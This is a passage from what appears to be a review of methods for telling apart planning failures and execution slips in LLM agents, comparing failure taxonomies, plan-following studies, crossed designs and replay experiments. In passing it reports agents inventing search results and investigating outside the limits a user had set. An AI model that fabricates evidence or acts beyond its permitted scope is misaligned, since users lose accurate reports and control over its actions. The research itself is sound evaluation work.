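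| Database | 53 | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |

These figures imply that planning errors caused 51% of all failures. The paper's figures for each model (64.9% for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude) imply 57%. The two totals should match, so the percentages are only approximate.

The robot-arm figure mostly reflects how the test works. The agent writes a complete list of movements in advance and a simulator carries them out, so the agent has almost nothing to execute.

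*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* concludes that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Success rates did fall with length, and on the robot-arm tasks the GPT-5 models went from 93% on the shortest to 7% on the longest. But the paper breaks down the causes of failure by domain and by model, not by task length, so its percentages do not show whether the mix of causes changes as tasks get longer. Memory failures also do not dominate overall. Memory limitation accounts for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, and catastrophic forgetting accounts for at most another 2.5% and 4.4%, respectively.

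The bigger problem is that HORIZON also counts wrong actions under a good high-level plan as planning errors. These include syntax errors and wrong command options, many of which Reason would call slips. The published percentages combine them with bad sub-plans, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete.

Many of the web failures may be wrong actions of this kind. The researchers built the long web tasks from short ones that GPT-5-mini had already solved, so it could evidently plan each piece. The combined tasks require some extra planning, since the agent has to split up the request and keep the answers separate, but they also add many chances to lose track of its progress or leave something out.

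HORIZON's result is therefore compatible with research that blames execution. Sinha and colleagues' models failed despite having a correct plan, but HORIZON's judge could have labelled their wrong steps as planning errors. HORIZON's researchers even list Sinha and colleagues' paper as an example of work on catastrophic forgetting.

A fair comparison would require reclassifying wrong actions and memory failures as execution failures. For GPT-5-mini, execution failures would then make up at least 18% of all failures if every planning error was a bad sub-plan, and at least 83% if every planning error was a wrong action. The published labels are not detailed enough to narrow that range.

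### The same error under different names

Deshpande and colleagues divide errors differently, into reasoning errors, planning and coordination errors, and system execution errors. The last category covers faults such as missing passwords, rate limits and timeouts, so it has little to do with slips. In one of their runs, an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. This is about as clear a slip as a transcript can contain, but under this scheme it counts as a tool selection error, a type of reasoning error.

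Song and colleagues sorted 142 failed runs, on tasks such as changing flights and managing medical records, into three categories. In an exploration failure, the agent does not collect the information it needs. In an exploitation failure, it has the information but uses it wrongly. The third category is runs that reach the limit on turns or text. None of these categories matches planning or execution exactly. For example, an agent that retrieves only part of a patient's record may not have planned to get the rest, may have forgotten to, or may not have known there was more.

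Bi and colleagues' category "action mismatch" is much closer to a slip. It covers actions that contradict the reasoning the agent gave just before them.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) tries to combine such schemes by reducing more than sixty category names from 27 papers to six clusters. It concludes that turning an intention into a command is a separate source of failure from planning. A wrong command option therefore counts as a tool-use error in its scheme but as a planning error in HORIZON.

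The table shows where each scheme would most naturally put two execution errors.

| Scheme | A slip, such as a miscalculation or wrong command | A forgotten instruction or fact |
|---|---|---|
| *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* | Planning error | Forgetting or memory limitation |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Reasoning | Planning and coordination |
| Song and colleagues | Exploitation | Exploitation |
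| Wang and colleagues | Information processing | Entity mapping |
| Bi and colleagues | Action | Reasoning |
| Albayaydh and colleagues | Tool use | Long-horizon degradation |

Good agreement within a scheme does not solve this problem. Albayaydh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, a scheme for multi-agent systems that Mert Cemri and others published in 2025. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the system (about 42% of failures), misalignment between agents (37%), and failures to check the work or stop at the right time (21%). Its kappa is much higher than HORIZON's 0.61, but the coders were answering different questions, and it may be easier to see whether an agent stopped too early than whether it had an adequate plan.

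### One run, three labels

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to identify a snooker match and add up the points. The clues covered the players' breaks (scoring runs), the year the losing player turned professional, and the referee's career. Their account divides the run into eight steps:

- **Step 1:** The agent picks out the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking it against all the clues.
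- **Steps 2 and 3:** It gathers details of the match, calls it a strong candidate and looks into when Zhao turned professional.
- **Steps 4 to 6:** It researches the referee.
- **Step 7:** It says that Zhao, who turned professional in 2016, fits the clue about the losing player.
- **Step 8:** It finishes with the same match, which is the wrong one.

The failure would get different labels under three of the schemes. The first label below is Wang and colleagues' own. The others come from applying the published definitions, which another reader might apply differently.

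| Scheme | Step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | Committing to a wrong candidate |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | Exploration failure, because the agent never finds the right match |
| *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* | 1 or 7 | Instruction error, because the agent violates a stated condition |

The third label depends on the order in which HORIZON's labeller asks its questions. For the published examples, the labeller asks first whether the environment changed, then whether the agent violated an explicit condition, then whether the agent invented something, and last about planning and memory. A run that breaks a condition because of a bad plan is therefore labelled an instruction error.

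In Reason's terms, step 1 looks like a mistake, since even careful work on the wrong match could not produce the right answer. Step 7 looks like a slip, in which the agent mixes up the winner and the loser. Most of the simpler judges flagged only step 7, the most obvious error in the transcript, but it probably made no difference to the result. Brecel turned professional in 2011, which also fits the clue, so getting the players the right way round would not have exposed the wrong match.

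Even the label for step 1 is uncertain. The agent's plan was bad if it never meant to check all the clues before settling on a match, but step 1 was a lapse if it meant to and forgot.

### What transcripts leave out

Judges often miss early errors and notice their later effects instead. Wang and colleagues tested four language models on 1,000 runs with errors that experts had confirmed. Given the whole transcript, the models found the first error in only 10% to 16% of runs. A system that recorded the agent's claims and traced which later steps relied on each one raised the best result to 24%. Larger versions of one model family were not consistently better, although newer models may be.

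Results on Who&When, a set of 184 labelled runs from 2025, vary greatly with the kind of agent. Bi and colleagues' system found the labelled step in up to 78% of runs by automatically generated agent systems, but in only up to 34% of runs by hand-built ones. Bi and colleagues also question the labels, which usually mark the first possible mistake even though a capable agent may later repair it.

Bi and colleagues tested judges against known causes by inserting errors into successful runs that made them fail. Their system's best accuracy on these runs was 54%. This is a harder test than agreement between labellers, since two labellers can agree on the wrong cause.

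Finding a real error in a failed run does not prove that the error caused the failure. In Wang and colleagues' full set of 2,790 runs, 97.3% of the failed runs contained an error, but so did 36.9% of the successful ones. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with them were less likely to fail than runs with some rarer faults, such as missed checks. An evaluator who labelled only the failed runs would not see either pattern.

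Agents also differ in how much they say. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) studied four agents that judged whether warnings from a code-security scanner were real. At 60% of the way through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not yet expressed a leaning either way in 49% of sampled runs, and Gemini 3 Pro had not in 83%. Plans, which are different from leanings, may also go unstated, and a labeller who infers a plan from the agent's actions can easily mistake a slip for a deliberate choice. Even when an agent explains its actions, the explanation may not reflect what drove them.

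Some runs fit several causes equally well. In two of HORIZON's published examples, an agent finds the total for a cancelled order, $365.42, and then opens the shop's video games section instead of reporting the total. HORIZON attributes one failure to accumulated errors and the other to the agent no longer having the total in working memory. Either agent could also have been following a bad plan.

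One cause can also hide another. Song and colleagues changed a medical-records system to tell agents when there were more records to retrieve. Across 30 tasks, failures to find the necessary information fell from ten to none, but four runs now failed because they reached a limit on turns or text. Nobody could have predicted these new failures from labels for the first failure, because the agents had never got that far.

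### Why labelling is still useful

Labelling needs only records that most developers already keep, whereas tests that rerun a task after a change need a task that the evaluator can control and repeat. Expert labelling is still fairly expensive. Wang and colleagues' seven experts each spent over 300 hours to label 2,790 runs between them, or at least 45 minutes per run. GPT-5.4 cost far less, using about 6,000 tokens to read each test run. The claim-tracing system used about 18,000.

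Some execution errors are easy to find without knowing the agent's intention. In Dar's data, a text search is enough to find the 548 steps in which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 made malformed tool calls. Those steps are about 0.6% of all steps taken by the four agents.

Comparing transcripts can also reveal causes that are hard to see in a single one. In three of HORIZON's operating-system examples, the agent abruptly stops its work and counts the files in the /etc folder. The paper treats the command as unrelated to the task, but three agents are unlikely to have chosen the same folder by chance. Counting those files may have been the original short task, to which the researchers added steps, in which case the agents skipped ahead to it.

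Dar groups similar steps from large numbers of runs and describes five problems that users found this way. In one, a faulty tool returned no matches for searches that should have succeeded. The agents often worked around it and finished their tasks, so the scores looked normal. In another, runs kept failing because a credential had expired. In a third, agents were investigating things outside the limits that the user had set. Someone designing a test to separate planning from execution would have had no reason to check for any of these problems.

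A transcript can also suggest that the agent did not fail. All four of Dar's agents disagreed with the benchmark's answer on 574 of 2,737 security warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single software project, and the code the agents cited there does look vulnerable. Dar suggests that some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong.

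Labels can also lead to repairs even when they don't show whether the plan or its execution was at fault. After labelling agents' failures, Song and colleagues changed the agents' tools so that they would sort lists, calculate averages and report the current folder. Success rates improved by an average of 7.0% on tasks left out of the analysis.

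## How can an evaluation test the plan and its execution separately?

Final scores and transcripts usually come from runs in which the agent both made the plan and carried it out. An evaluator can learn more by replacing either the plan or the executor. Giving the agent a correct plan tests how well it executes, and having a reliable executor, such as a program, carry out the agent's plan tests whether that plan would have worked.

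### The crossed design

Using both replacements, separately and together, gives four conditions. Suppose that an evaluator runs 100 tasks in each, with these numbers of successes:

| | Agent executes | Reliable executor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 40 | 80 |
| Reference plan | 55 | 100 |

Running the reference plan with the reliable executor checks the setup. If this combination fails on many tasks, the reference plans, the executor or the scoring must be faulty, and the other three numbers are of little use.

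The reliable executor reached the goal with the agent's own plan on 80 tasks, so the plan was adequate on those tasks. If all 40 of the agent's own successes came from adequate plans, its 60 failures were 20 planning failures and 40 execution failures. Perfect execution would raise its score by 40 points, compared with 15 for perfect plans.

The agent may also succeed on some tasks where the reliable executor fails with the agent's written plan, by noticing the problem and changing course. If it did so on five tasks, it had 15 planning failures and 45 execution failures. The evaluator therefore needs to compare results task by task, preferably over several runs, and not just the totals.

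If the agent carried out its own adequate plans as well as it carries out reference plans, and if adequate plans were no more common on easy tasks than on hard ones, it should succeed on 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 of the tasks. It succeeded on 0.40. If this gap is not due to chance, it would suggest that the agent's own plans are harder to follow than the reference plans, perhaps because they are vaguer.

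But 100 tasks are too few to show that the shortfall is real. The standard error of a success rate *s* over *n* tasks is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which gives 0.049 for the rate of 0.40, 0.050 for 0.55 and 0.040 for 0.80. The standard error of the product is then

√((0.55 × 0.040)² + (0.80 × 0.050)²) ≈ 0.046

and the standard error of the gap between 0.44 and 0.40 is √(0.046² + 0.049²), or about 0.067. The gap is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17. It would take about 1,100 tasks for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors. (The calculation treats the three rates as independent. Running the same tasks in every condition usually makes the estimate more precise.)

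The larger differences are less likely to be due to chance. The gain from the reliable executor was 25 points larger than the gain from the reference plan, a difference of almost four standard errors. The reference plan's own gain of 15 points is only just over two standard errors.

The Tower of Hanoi experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly fill two of the cells. The model failed at about eight disks even with the procedure in its prompt, but the program it wrote for Lawsen solved the puzzle with 15 disks. These results fit an execution failure, although they come from different experiments.

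### Checking the plan alone

If a task has exact rules, a program can serve as the reliable executor and check the plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language and hid the formal specification of each task from them. In the offline condition, the model wrote a complete plan, and a program checked whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. In the online condition, the model acted through one tool call at a time, and an impossible action ended the run.

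The best offline combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best online combination solved 40%. The 1,800 runs amount to one per task for each combination, so each percentage is based on 40 runs. The gap is still nearly four standard errors.

The online tasks were no harder than the offline ones, because an online agent could ask for the task description, write the plan it would have written offline, and carry it out. The call limit was high enough for this, allowing at least three calls for each action in the shortest solution.

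The online agents may never have made a complete plan, so execution may not explain the whole gap. They seldom looked at the current state before acting, and most of their failed runs ended with an impossible action. An agent could make this error because it lost track of the state while following a good plan, or because it chose each action as it went. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator would have to make the agent write its plan first and then carry out that plan online.

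Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of runs. These failures are easier to classify as planning failures, because even careful execution can't complete an impossible task.

A plan checker can also show how a plan fails. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports how often plans reached the goal and what share of their actions were possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans reached the goal only 42% of the time, but a relatively large share of their actions were possible, as in the wrong-peg run. Only 13.9% of Llama 405B's planned actions were possible. These models are old, but the distinction still matters. A model that plans impossible actions may not know what the actions do, while one that plans possible actions but misses the goal needs a better plan.

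### Do agents keep to the plans they declare?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agent chose one action at a time without a written plan. In the second, the agent wrote a plan, then ran the same step-by-step loop with the plan included as text. In the third, the agent declared one of four planning modes, and a program passed the task to an executor built for that mode.

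A predefined plan is fixed at the start, while a sequential plan can change after every step. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals for separate workers. In search mode, the agent tries several plans, each from a fresh start, and a model judge picks the best run.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). When agents had their plan only as text, a program checked whether they carried out the plan's steps in order. The program allowed extra actions between steps, so an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop could look on two countertops and still count as following its plan.

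The table shows how often agents kept their plans. Each range runs from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

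The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but this omits one of the nine results. Gemma kept only 12.1% of its plans on SWE-bench, so the full range is 12–45%. The WebArena figures are less certain because the paper's text and table differ. The text gives 66–69%, with plans averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, while the table gives 42–68% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps.

Agents kept long plans less often, but they may have followed each step just as faithfully, because one missing step breaks a plan and a long plan has more steps to miss. If an agent had an 81% chance of keeping each step, it would keep about 39% of plans with 4–5 steps, 25% of those with 6–7 and 15% of those with 8–10. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept 39%, 31% and 10%.

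Whether an agent kept its plan is also partly a matter of opinion. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 (kappa 0.35). The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas 0.31 and 0.34).

### Where the gain on ALFWorld came from

DeepSeek's rise from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld looks like evidence that the agents had good plans but executed them badly. The table shows what changed between the two figures.

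| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44% | 6% | 38% | 46% |
| Plan as text | 48% | 4% | 36% | 47% |
| Declared mode, matching executor | 72% | 5% | 42% | 46% |
| Best single mode for the benchmark | 92% | 6% | 44% | 58% |
| At least one of the four modes succeeds | 95% | 10% | 55% | 74% |

When DeepSeek chose the mode itself, success on ALFWorld rose to 72%. Using search on every task gave 92%, but the researchers identified search as the best mode only after running all four. Search also carried out about 3.3 plans per task. Oota and colleagues tested how much the extra attempts mattered by running the agent without a plan three times and letting the same judge choose among the attempts. This gave 53%, while the hierarchical mode reached 84% without repeated attempts, so retries explain only a small part of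 the gain.

The executors also changed the plans, so better execution doesn't explain all of the rest. A hierarchical plan for an ALFWorld task had about 13 parts, roughly twice as many as a predefined one. The predefined mode, which comes closest to carrying out an unchanged plan more strictly, reached 56%, a gain of eight points. Even that executor was not reliable in the sense the crossed design requires, because the same language model still chose the actions and finished the whole plan on only 59% of the tasks.

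Running every planning mode on every task helps to separate a bad choice of mode from bad execution. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek lost about 20 points by not always choosing search. Its choices did not suit the individual tasks either. Shuffling them at random between tasks would have given an average success rate of 74.5%, slightly above the 72% it achieved. For 95% of the tasks, at least one mode succeeded, but three attempts with search alone solved 98%, so most of the remaining failures needed another attempt more than a different mode.

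The experiment also shows why a model judge's score for a plan is a poor substitute for running it. The judge scored DeepSeek's text plans higher than the search plans (2.84 versus 2.53 out of 3), but 48% of runs with the text plans succeeded, compared with 91% with the search plans. For single tasks, the correlation between plan score and success never exceeded 0.18, partly because most plans scored near the maximum and so the scores varied little.

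### Changing only how the agent chooses

An evaluator can also keep execution fixed and improve the planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* did this with questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. Every network contained a path to the answer, nothing happened at random, and the software carried out each chosen move exactly.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing a move. The single-step agent took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial paths but ranked them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulated two steps before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulated many longer paths, used the results to revise the scores of early moves, and planned again after each move.

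They also built traps into the first choice by finding moves that looked good but led away from the answer. An error here means making a move that isn't on any shortest path.

| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Still reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

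These look like planning failures. An error at the first or second step is too early to be explained by a long context or a forgotten subgoal, and considering more moves did not help as long as the agent judged them by their immediate appeal. All the strategies did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap.

Many of the paths were only two to four links long, so the experiment provides little evidence about execution over hundreds of steps. Looking ahead also gave the agent accurate information about what lay further along each path, which may account for some of the gain. The recovery rates are hard to compare because the strategies made different errors, and FLARE's may have been milder. FLARE also helped outside these networks, raising the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o mini from 61.3% to 77.8%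 on 200 ALFWorld tasks.

### Would a restart repeat the error?

If an agent goes wrong at step 20, the evaluator can restore the situation at step 19 and rerun the agent from there several times. As with repeated runs of a whole task, an error that keeps recurring suggests a bad plan but does not prove it, since the agent can also fail a hard step every time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a restart would help in 95 failed runs, mostly from the Who&When collection. The model Claude read each transcript and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. These errors tended to come early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in Who&When.

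Of the 95 errors, 34 occurred while agents were carrying out actions, 24 while they were deliberating, 13 when they took on the task, and 10 while they were interpreting a result. The other 14 occurred during checking, recovery or the final handover. The phase shows when an error occurred, and an agent can make a bad decision while carrying out a task, so these counts do not mean that execution failures outnumbered planning failures. When the errors are grouped by kind, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 25 were inventions, such as a search result the agent had never seen.

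Claude judged that in 35 runs, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state that several agents shared.

Those 56 runs are consistent with the idea that a restart cannot fix a bad plan, but they are weak evidence because nobody restarted them. Wang and colleagues also did not have people make their own annotations to compare with Claude's. The earliest error Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs, though Claude and the human annotators were not looking for quite the same thing.

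Some failures had nothing to do with planning or execution. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by hand-built systems, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. An evaluator should remove such runs before looking for the causes of the remaining failures.

### Correcting one step and rerunning

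A more precise test changes one action and lets the agent continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses this method to find steps whose correction turns failure into success. The step to correct often comes before the one where the damage occurs. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that an agent issuing a wrong refund has usually decided on it earlier.

The agent might also have succeeded on a second try without any correction, so *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) added a control. Its agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office for an online shop. For each of 62 failed runs, another model read the transcript and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The system restored the exact state before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. As the control, it did the same with the agent's original action,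 then subtracted that success rate from the rate with the replacement.

The control mattered because replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time with nothing corrected. Of the 13 models that diagnosed the failures, Grok 4.7 did best, raising success by 51.3 points after subtracting the control (95% interval 40 to 63). The lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3 points. There were five runs that no model repaired.

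In one run, an agent handled a late delivery over 44 steps but sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven of the models replaced the email, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Two models had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and three out of five continuations succeeded, compared with none with the original step. One model changed a refund just before the email, and all five continuations failed, whereas three out of five succeeded with the original refund.

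Canale and Soulis removed explanatory text from the replacement actions so that the diagnosing model could not give the agent a new plan. A successful correction therefore shows that the agent could finish the task from there, but not that the original plan was good. For example, changing the first move of the wrong-peg run could make it succeed, because the faulty rule happens to give the right moves afterwards, but the solver would still fail the next three-disk puzzle.

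A correction can also supply knowledge. In 17 of the failed runs with photographs or scanned labels, the agent never opened an attachment, and the repair often made it do so. The agent may have forgotten to open the attachments, or it may never have planned to.

The choice of runs also limits the result. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts and that rarely disappeared on replay. This makes the measurements more stable but leaves out most chance slips, the execution failures that a retry would fix.

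Correcting one step may not be enough if two steps caused the failure together. Shah's method therefore changes steps in different combinations and divides responsibility for the failure among them. In an artificial test with two known causes, it assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and assigned almost nothing to a harmless third step.

Reruns are harder when the run involves a person. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changed one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replayed the user's later messages unchanged, but the user might have responded differently to the new reply.

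### Asking the agent and showing it the state

An evaluator can pause a run and ask the agent to describe the current state and its next subgoal. If the agent describes the state correctly but names a bad subgoal, the plan is probably wrong. If it names a good subgoal but describes the state incorrectly, it has probably lost track of what has happened. If both answers are right but the next action is wrong, the error looks like an execution slip. The evaluator should question a copy of the run, because answering could remind the agent of something it had forgotten.

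*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the last 81 turns waiting for a reply. If asked for its next subgoal, it would presumably have said that it needed the location from Alex, which was correct. It would probably have given the wrong name if asked who had received the message. Such questions would not explain why it renamed the account.

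Showing the agent the current state before every action tests the same thing without relying on its answers. If the agent then succeeds more often, it was probably losing track of the state. If it keeps choosing bad moves, as the models did when Su and colleagues told them every Tower of Hanoi position, the problem is more likely to be planning. Letting the agent ask for the state is a weaker test because it may not ask, and the agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues studied usually didn't. Hiding the state is even riskier because it may change how the agent plans, as it did for the students in Morgan and Patrick's study.

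An evaluation can test whether an agent forgets steps by repeating the plan during the run. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents under eight variations of a plan and found that periodic reminders could reduce departures from the plan and improve success. The agent has already read everything in a reminder, so such a gain is good evidence that it had stopped using a plan it still had.

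### When the supplied plan does the hard part

A reference plan can make a task easier in ways that have little to do with planning. If an evaluator who knows the mug is in the third cupboard writes "open the third cupboard", the agent no longer has to search. The plan should use only what the agent could have known at that point.

The supplied plan may also solve so much of the task that little remains to execute, or so little that the agent must still do most of the planning. Testing plans at several levels of detail solves this. Suppose the agent in the crossed design succeeds on 42 tasks with a general outline, 55 with a list of subgoals and 95 with every action written out. It can carry out single actions and doesn't need help with the outline. Its main weakness is turning subgoals into actions, which is an execution failure if the outline counts as the plan and a planning failure if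 the plan includes every action.

For most software tasks, no program can carry out an instruction such as "find the cause of the bug". The evaluator can use a person or a stronger model as the executor, but either may repair a bad plan without saying so. To measure how often this happens, the evaluator can give the executor some plans known to be wrong. If the executor succeeds with many of them, its success with the agent's plans is weak evidence that those plans are good.

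### When no single plan is right

An agent that leaves its plan may be doing the right thing. The students in Law and colleagues' study rearranged the poor plan they had learned and did about as well as those who had learned a good one. The programming agents seem to have been worse at this, since Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that they did worse with a poor plan than with none. Evaluators therefore shouldn't count every departure from the plan as a failure. They should check whether runs that left the plan succeeded more or less often than runs that kept to it, and restart some of the runs that left the plan from the point where they left it, under the original plan.

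Having several correct plans for a task is a problem only when evaluators compare the agent's plan with a reference. If they have a reliable executor carry out the plan, or rerun the task after a correction, they can accept any plan that reaches the goal.

Tasks that change along the way are harder to test. If a shop sells out of an item halfway through an order, the original plan will fail however well the agent carries it out, even though it may have been the best plan available. The evaluator should record each new plan and judge it by what the agent knew at the time. The crossed design can still work if the evaluator replays the same changes in every condition and includes instructions for them in the reference plan, such as what to buy instead.

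### What each measurement would indicate

Each test in the table leaves some results ambiguous, so it is best to use several on the same tasks.

| Measurement | Points to planning | Points to execution | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a reference plan | Success rises sharply | Success stays low | The plan may supply knowledge, or leave detailed planning to the agent |
| Give the agent's plan to a reliable executor | The plan fails | The plan succeeds | The executor may repair the plan, or the agent may not have followed this plan in its own run |
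| Supply plans at several levels of detail | Success rises once the plan includes the missing decisions | Success stays low even with every action listed | A gain between subgoals and actions fits both descriptions |
| Improve how the agent looks ahead | First errors come later and more runs succeed | Little changes | Looking ahead may also supply knowledge |
| Restart just before the first error | The agent repeats the error | The agent usually succeeds | A hard step can cause the same slip every time, and a plan can vary by chance |
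| Correct one step and rerun, with a control | No single correction helps | One correction rescues most reruns | There may be several slips, or the correction may hide a bad plan |
| Ask for the state and next subgoal | The state is right but the subgoal is wrong | The state is wrong, or both are right and the action is wrong | The answer may not reflect what drives the agent's actions |
| Show the state before every action | The agent still chooses bad moves | Success rises | A clear view of the state can also make planning easier |
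| Repeat the plan during the run | Little changes | Success rises | The agent may read the reminder and still neglect it |
| Repeat the whole task | Runs fail in the same way | Runs fail at scattered steps | Plans can vary between runs, and slips can recur |
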